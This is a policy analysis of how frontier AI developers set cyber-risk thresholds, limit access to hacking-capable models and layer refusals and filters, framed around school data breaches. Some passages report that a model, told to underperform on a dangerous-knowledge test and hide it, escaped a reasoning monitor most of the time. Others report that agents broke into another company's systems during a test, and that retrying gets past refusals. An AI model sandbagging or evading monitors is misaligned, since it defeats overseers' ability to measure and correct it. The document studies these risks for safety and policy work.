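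The framework is fairly precise about abilities but much less so about safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists examples, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, but doesn't define what would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the standard for High models "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. The criticism seems fair because once a model has crossed a threshold, its release depends entirely on whether OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient.

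### High and Critical

OpenAI has two levels for hacking ability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards against the model causing harm on its own before employees use it on a large scale. It must also protect the model's files from theft.

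OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as at release. It must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

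Neither cyber level mentions beginners, whereas OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives meaningful help to "novice" actors with a basic technical background. A trial like RAND's would therefore be direct evidence for the biological rating but only indirect evidence for the cyber one. Leaving beginners out of the cyber levels makes some sense for agents, because an agent that can run a whole attack can do so for anyone. But a model that explains easy attacks well and fails at hard ones could help many beginners without reaching the High level for cyber.

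In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI did this as a precaution, which it says it sometimes takes when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence. In March it extended the protections to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model to have them, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

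GPT-6 Astra reached the next level, Critical, about seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On September 1 it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, and two days later it released the model.

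OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI paused this training partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls, while OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. This satisfied the framework if the new controls were good enough for a Critical model, which only OpenAI was in a position to decide.

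In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it still described the update as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model required while preparing to release one. The safeguards may well have been good, but developers set thresholds in advance so that they can decide what is required before a model is ready for release.

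The process can still delay a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework gives the group a part in every release that the framework covers. The difference may only be looser wording.

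Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What other developers count

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds in February 2026. The table shows which attackers and attacks they cover.

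| Developer | Attacker's skill | Attack or target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Not stated | Well-protected company networks, zero-days in popular software, or large-scale fraud |
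| Microsoft, High | Low to medium | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | Major flaws for the low-skilled attacker, hardened targets for the expert |
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Reasonably hardened targets, or useful flaws found and exploited automatically |

Microsoft's thresholds address hacking by beginners most directly. Its Critical level covers a model that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. But "meaningful" is imprecise, as are "material" and "significant" in other companies' policies. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about how much help is too much. For example, companies could disagree about whether the novices' 18-point gain in RAND's trial was significant, because it was large but might have been due to chance.

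Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, would have fitted the school case better. One of its two cyber thresholds covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The other covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, such as many school districts. By February 2026 the Forum listed a single level, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

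Google DeepMind's newer wording no longer mentions amateurs or weak targets, but it has the advantage that expected harm adds up across attacks. A very large number of small break-ins could in principle reach a severe total, though they would count only if Google DeepMind regards each one as "high impact". Meta's fraud threshold is better here because it explicitly covers widespread damage to individuals.

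Anthropic's entry includes finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and organising large intrusions that are hard to detect. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic was to investigate this ability, which might call for stronger safeguards, but it had not set a formal threshold with fixed consequences. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. In April it kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding flaws, but a decision about one model gives outsiders less to check than a written threshold does.

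### Whether a school break-in would count

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. PowerSchool lost just over $14 million in the largest known breach of school data. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, it would take about 14,000 breaches of that size to reach the threshold. A pupil who changes his grades would cause almost no financial damage. Exposing children's medical records can hurt the children badly, but it is unlikely to count as grave injury to thousands of people.

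A school break-in might also fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be "net new", meaning that people could not already have caused it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Pupils were breaking into school systems before then. OpenAI also counts harm that is new for a particular kind of attacker or at a particular cost, so a break-in by a 14-year-old who had no way in before could qualify as net new, but it would still fail the severity requirement.

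The wording about abilities also leaves a gap. A district with old software and no multifactor authentication is hardly a "reasonably hardened" target, so a model could break into it without being able to automate attacks on better-defended networks. Such a model might still be rated High if it could find and exploit useful flaws automatically, but probably not if it mostly helped people use stolen passwords and known flaws. The models that solved all of RAND's challenges were already on general sale.

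A developer restricts dangerous features for everyone, whatever the target. The standard version of Astra refuses more advanced hacking tasks, including writing exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A pupil who asks for an exploit should get the same refusal whether he wants to attack a bank or his school. OpenAI also says in its framework that its safeguards cover many harms below the severe level.

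This reply is strong for the newest models, which are far more capable than an attack on a poorly defended school requires. It is weaker for tasks that don't look advanced. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards must robustly prevent attacks on "hardened" systems and targets, but someone with a teacher's password needs no exploit and may only want help finding their way around the system or writing a convincing message. The reply also doesn't cover older, cheaper or open-weight models that never triggered the protections.

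A threshold low enough to catch every kind of help with hacking a school would be hard to set, because a model that explains how passwords work or how to read a scan helps teachers, students and the district's own technician as well as beginner hackers. The thresholds are reasonable for deciding when a model needs exceptional protection, but they are a poor test of whether the model is safe to give to a curious 15-year-old.

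### Counting only the extra help

Developers often use the argument from marginal risk, which holds that a model should count as dangerous only if it adds to what attackers can already do. If anyone can find an explanation of a flaw with a search engine or get it from another company's model, refusing to provide it inconveniences honest users and stops hardly any attackers. Uplift is also measured by comparison with ordinary tools.

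How much a model appears to help attackers depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose 10% of beginners could complete a certain attack with the tools of 2021, 40% can with models already on sale, and 45% could with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with the models already on sale. If seven successive releases each added 5 points, success would rise from 10% to 45%, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

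Amazon's cyber threshold compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, so models can more easily stay below it as those tools improve. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by always comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. After enough years, though, almost every model would look dangerous by that comparison, including ones whose help had become available everywhere.

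OpenAI also says it may relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's and share information to support that claim. With Astra, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead.

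These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not rule one out. Suppose a careless company blocks 50% of dangerous requests, while two careful ones block 90%. Each careful company could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the careless one, but beginners would then get dangerous help from both more often. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition, and each could reason that attackers would otherwise have used the careless company's model.

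That reasoning also assumes that beginners can use whatever exists. An open-weight model may match a closed one on tests but still need an expensive computer, or a harness that a beginner wouldn't know how to set up. The fair comparison is with the tools that the kind of attacker in question would find and manage to use. Skilled criminals can use nearly everything available, but teenagers may have to wait months until somebody packages the open-weight model as a simple app.

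### Who checks the developers

Developers choose most of their outside testers. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators when suitable ones are available and it thinks a model warrants deeper testing. For Astra, it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations. AISI and Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability. Outside testers can only report what they find, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model.

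AISI also examined whether monitoring could catch Astra doing something it shouldn't. It found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as greater control over the reasoning it writes down. But according to OpenAI, AISI's limited time kept it from finishing its tests of Astra working as an agent. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

Thresholds also depend on models doing their best in tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly underperformed. Astra already has the highest cyber rating, so the danger is greater for a later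 model that seems to fall just below a threshold.

Developers also have some legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The framework serves as OpenAI's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks under the California law, and as its public summary, under the EU code, of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks and protects its models. OpenAI also has procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities when the law requires it.

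In this document, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures are far lower than those in its Preparedness Framework, but $1 billion is still about 71 times the cost of the PowerSchool breach, and damage from separate attacks can't be added together to reach it. The document mentions making it easier for malicious people to start hacking, but only as a way of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".

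OpenAI also wrote the legal document's three tiers of hacking ability. The top tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and the middle one is close to High but adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". The document therefore lowers the amount of harm that counts but not the threshold for ability. It is mainly useful to outsiders for comparing what OpenAI has promised with what it does.

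OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level. Shared limits would make it harder for companies to use a less careful rival as an excuse, and OpenAI argues that they would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

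OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other tests. Perplexity may track general ability, but it does not directly measure hacking skill or how much a model helps beginners. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because the company calculated them on its internal code.

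## Limiting who may use the strongest models

A developer that considers a model too good at hacking to sell to everyone can still offer it to some people. In 2026 Anthropic gave access to organisations it had picked individually, and later split one model into a public version and a restricted one. Anthropic and OpenAI also began checking the identity of people who applied for wider permissions. These limits keep most teenagers away from the most dangerous versions, at least for a while. They cannot prevent an approved user from sharing access, and they stop mattering once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

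### Chosen organisations

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, the same day as its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

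Anthropic chose the participants itself, and other organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

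The main criterion was the damage an attack could do. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No school district comes close to that number. Even PowerSchool held records on only about 70 million people, going by the figures in the ransom demand. Anthropic didn't present 100 million as a strict minimum, so a company of PowerSchool's size might still have qualified.

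Giving the model to the company that makes a student information system could protect schools better than giving it to the schools, because the company can fix a flaw for every district at once. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic thought the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching them. Each patch a district installs removes one way in for a beginner, whichever model he uses. But Lane got into PowerSchool with a contractor's password, which a search for flaws in the company's code would probably not have prevented.

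### Identity checks

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it aims to reach many defenders but give more access to those who can show that they deserve more trust.

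The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for hacking, which approved specialists may use to write exploits and to attack systems with the owner's permission.

At first, Blue unlocked very little of what an attacker would want. OpenAI tested its models on requests for help with advanced tasks, such as getting past a login or gaining wider permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. The newer GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less often under Blue, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless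 the user has Red.

OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused. An organisation that already has Red needs separate approval for this model and can use it only from approved internet addresses.

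An individual who wants Daybreak must have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI then checks the applicant's identity using a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18. Its support staff cannot overrule a decision or explain the reasons for it.

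The checks aren't perfect. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form for organisations, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

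Anthropic expanded a similar scheme on October 6. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds writing exploits and breaking into systems with permission. Only organisations can apply. They need background checks and proof of their work, such as an accreditation or a past test report, and may have up to 75 approved users.
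- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Glasswing members are moving to this tier.

Every tier forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things.

Individual applicants for Defense Access need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules include it in every tier, even the one open to individuals. If the rules apply as written, access to Mythos models widened in six months from about 50 organisations to any researcher who passes the check, though with safeguards that still block most offensive work.

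An identity check also records who the user is. Lane was a college student when he broke into PowerSchool and was old enough to satisfy OpenAI's age rule, so a check might not have excluded him. But he would have had to give his real name to a company that monitors what its users do. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for that purpose. Someone who fears arrest may be deterred more by being identified to such a company than by the chance of failing the check.

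### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a Fable user asks for risky help with hacking or biology, filters detect the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards.

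Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions, which it released on November 9. They cost the same, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and exploit writing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

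Splitting its best model lets the developer sell it to everyone without also selling its hacking ability. But whether the public can use that ability then depends on filters. Before June, ordinary customers couldn't send requests to Mythos Preview. Now anyone can send requests to the same underlying model as Mythos, and the filters have to recognise the dangerous ones.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also capable. It is newer than Opus 4.6, which RAND's researchers used when Claude Code solved all their challenges, though it has safeguards of its own. The gap between the restricted model and the public ones may not be very wide. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published flaws its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Much of the ability is therefore already in models that the public can use,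 but safeguards restrict it.

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said that a demonstration it had examined turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, and that it knew of no harm caused by such a bypass.

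The government seems to have imposed the controls because it feared misuse for hacking, although no attack was known. This is only Anthropic's account, and Anthropic had an incentive to make the bypass sound trivial because it wanted its product back. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had to shut out Americans too, presumably because it couldn't tell which of its hundreds of millions of users were foreign. Identity checks would have let it cut off only foreigners, but they would also mean collecting identity documents from everyone who wants to use a chatbot.

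### What a teenager with a parent's card would meet

The table takes a 15-year-old with no security experience who can pay for any ordinary subscription with a parent's card.

| Form of access | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | What the teenager meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic chose | How much harm an attack on them could do, and their own security | Mythos models | Nothing he can buy |
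| Daybreak Blue | Individual defenders and organisations | For individuals, ID, paid plan and security key | Fewer refusals in defensive work | Rejection because of his age |
| Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | Identity, account security and intended use | Models trained for hacking | Rejection because of his age |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Security staff and individual researchers | ID, perhaps a selfie, and a description of the work | Mythos, with fewer blocks on defensive work | A demand for official ID and for an account of security work he doesn't do |
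| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences | Proof of past work and background checks | Writing exploits and authorised break-ins | No way to apply as an individual |
| Claude Fable | The general public | No proof of security work | The public version of the model | Access, but a weaker model answers risky requests |

The card pays for an account but doesn't give him access to the versions with wider permissions. His selfie wouldn't match a parent's passport photo, and an approved account would carry the name of whoever passed the check. These are real obstacles for a boy acting on impulse, and even a two-day wait for an answer might make him lose interest.

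Limiting access to the strongest models protects a school only if the attacker needs those models. They may add little to what an attacker can get elsewhere if he has a teacher's password or is attacking a network full of old, well-known flaws.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

A restricted model is also at risk from everyone who already has access to it. The private group that got into Mythos Preview on launch day gathers information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, on April 21, after group members gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

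Bloomberg's source said that the group had used Mythos regularly but not for hacking. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reported that the members had been building simple websites, and that one of them claimed they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond one outside vendor's environment. It did not confirm how many people were involved, what they had done or whether they had reached other models. It made these statements while its inquiry was still going on, so they were an interim position rather than the inquiry's result.

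The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group gained access. The evidence that its members did nothing harmful is weaker, because they would be unlikely to tell a reporter if they had committed a crime. Still, nothing public suggests that they attacked anyone.

The group seems to have had help from an insider at one of Anthropic's contractors who had access to the model. Vetting organisations does little about this danger, because a trustworthy organisation can still employ an untrustworthy person. Lindner, the security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that every addition to those given access made a leak more likely.

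If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of sharing it with an outsider during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with 50 people (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 86% with 2,000. If each of roughly 200 Glasswing members filled the 25 places that Anthropic now allows, 5,000 people would have access and the chance would exceed 99%. The 0.1% is invented, but access will probably leak sooner or later from any programme large enough to help many defenders, even if nearly everyone in it is honest.

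Developers can still make leaks of access smaller and easier to trace. Limiting the number of users, requiring security keys that can't be copied and allowing only approved internet addresses make access harder to share. A developer can also close an account if it notices a problem, but no one can recall a stolen copy of the model.

Unauthorized use is hard to notice, however. People who use Mythos to build websites do nothing that a monitor for cyberattacks would detect. An intruder's hacking would look strange on an ordinary account, but it might not stand out much here because approved users routinely look for flaws and write exploits.

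Lindner concluded, without giving evidence, that if a random chat group could get in, China must have done so already. The episode is more directly relevant to teenagers, because the people involved seem to have been hobbyists in an online chat rather than spies. A 15-year-old who would fail every identity check could belong to a group like that. The program used against Kaikatsu Club also spread through a group chat, and one insider could spread access to a model in the same way.

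### When the restriction runs out

Restricting access to a model loses most of its value against misuse once someone releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities. Its developer cannot ban users or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and measured it at four to seven months in July 2026.

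Both ends of the range come from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few simulated networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

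Adding the gap to the date a restricted model appeared gives a rough expiry date. The table also includes a ten-month gap, the longest AISI measured in 2025.

| Restricted model | Announced | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
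| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The first row depends on the gap having held through the autumn. The gap may well not have held, because open models had further to go this time. On AISI's 32-step range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then made no further progress, while Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. We could tell whether an open model had caught up only by testing an open-weight model released in the autumn on the same range, with the same token limit. A high score on short exercises wouldn't be enough, since GLM-5.2 did better on those than on the range.

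In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one competitor was already close, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step range as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still control who used it and how.

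A model that could help a non-expert hack a poorly defended school may already be available for anyone to download. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges with models no newer than Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2, which has been downloadable since June, matches Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 can solve RAND's challenges, and its weaker results on long attacks suggest that it might fail the hardest ones. Either way, the restrictions on Mythos don't limit access to models of that level.

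Cost is unlikely to stop many people either. AISI estimated that a long run on its range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These estimates use the prices that the models' developers charge. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker on the range and did worse than a model released seven months earlier. Beginners who use a hosted model don't need an expensive computer, but whoever hosts it could monitor their requests. To keep their requests private, they would have to run the model themselves, and a large model needs hardware that few families own.

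The later rows of the table suggest that the restricted models keep improving, so approved defenders can stay several months ahead. The models that beginners can download improve at about the same rate. The lead helps a district only if somebody uses those months to find flaws in the software it runs and the district then installs the patches.

### Small defenders

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time, at most 0.1% of that number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quoted Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who thought that giving a capability to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed Claude Fable 5 because it let everyone check their own systems.

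A school district can now apply for Defense Access like other organisations, if it has someone who regularly does security work. It must confirm that it uses multifactor authentication and, from December 15, 2026, a phishing-resistant kind. PowerSchool would have failed the multifactor requirement when Lane broke in, and many of the badly defended districts that most need help would presumably fail it too. The requirement is still sensible, because an attacker who took over a district's account would also get its access to Mythos.

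Almost no school can qualify for Red Team Access. An organisation that wants to test its own defences has to show, for example, a recognised security certificate or a year-long programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also name its testing team, which a district with one technician doesn't have.

Smaller organisations can get some of the benefit without using the model themselves. Since August, Anthropic has offered customers on its Enterprise plan a service in which Mythos scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a finished result, such as a patch, and cannot steer the model towards an attack. Code scanning helps companies that write software for schools more than the schools themselves, which mostly buy their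 software.

A better route for a district is to hire a company that has access. Anthropic lets an approved firm use its models on a customer's behalf if the firm's own staff review the results and the customer never prompts the model. In June, the ordinary trusted-access rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbade members to serve outside customers. That month OpenAI also launched a partner programme that allowed vetted security companies to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The partners now include Cisco, Fortinet and Sophos, which sell security products widely. A district that already pays one of them might benefit without applying, but this route doesn't help districts that cannot afford a security company.

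Both developers also offer credits: Anthropic has set aside $35 million for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion for defenders. OpenAI's credits are meant to support people who protect critical infrastructure such as electricity and water, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Schools may therefore not be among the first to receive them.

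Exclusion probably harms a school less than a small security firm. A school district can turn on multifactor authentication to protect against stolen logins without a restricted model. Anthropic's public models can already review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. Researchers who look for new flaws have more to lose. Some complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's earlier figures support this complaint, since Blue raised the share of advanced requests completed only from 1.5% to 2%. The newer GPT-6 models may have reduced the disadvantage.

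OpenAI excludes teenagers who hunt for flaws legally. A 16-year-old who reports flaws to companies for a reward is refused access, as is one who wants to hack his school. OpenAI probably has no easy way to tell them apart, and a mistake could be serious, but the rule deprives defenders of some talented people.

### Companies as judges of trust

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Neither company is neutral, because selective access lets both earn money from dangerous abilities while limiting who gets them. Axios also notes that both were considering going public. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so Anthropic's choice could give them an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

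Outsiders also couldn't judge Anthropic's early choices, though the company may have had good reasons for them. It did not publish a full list of the organisations with access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not have access in April, although the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model.

The current programmes are more open, because they have written criteria and anyone who meets them can apply. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. The companies still have a lot of discretion. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which favours a large security company over a school district that only wants to protect itself. OpenAI also warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its specialised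 models.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could take over some decisions from companies with a commercial interest, but governments might still cut off defenders' access. The order of June 12 removed access to Mythos 5 for everyone, including defenders, and when the US government approved the model's return, Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations.

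## Limiting what a model will do for its users

Most people who use a frontier model never prove who they are. A 15-year-old could open an ordinary account and ask for help breaking into his school's grading system to raise a mark. Developers therefore also limit what the model will do for unverified users. They use several layers of safeguards because each layer misses some misuse.

### One request through the layers

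The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The pupil's request is easy to recognise as harmful because he has stated his purpose. Anthropic does not allow even the security professionals it has vetted to make requests with a stated malicious intent. Training works less well when the user hides the purpose or describes it in an unusual way.

Anthropic (2026) tested its models as coding agents on 61 hacking-related requests that break its rules, such as writing malicious software, and ran each request ten times. With the company's extra filters switched off, Opus 5.5 refused 81% of the time, Haiku 5.5 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. Opus may have complied every time with about 12 of the 61 requests, or only occasionally with many more. If every attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once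 about 65% of the time (1 − 0.81⁵).

Filters, separate programs that check the conversation as it happens, catch some of what training misses. OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra uses a fast filter to pick out messages related to hacking or to biological and chemical weapons. A slower model then decides what kind of help the answer would give and blocks it if the risk is high. In riskier settings, another filter monitors patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a further check clears or blocks it.

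Filters cover only the topics their designers chose. Anthropic's hacking filters for Claude Fable 5 cover password theft but not scams and deception that involve no malware or hacking, though other filters cover some of this. A pupil's request for a friendly message to a teacher could fall inside or outside the hacking filters' scope, depending on whether he mentions that he wants the teacher's password.

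If training misses 15% of harmful requests and the filters miss 10%, then 1.5% get through, assuming the two layers fail independently. But wording that gets past the model's training may also get past a filter. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters to make shared failures less likely.

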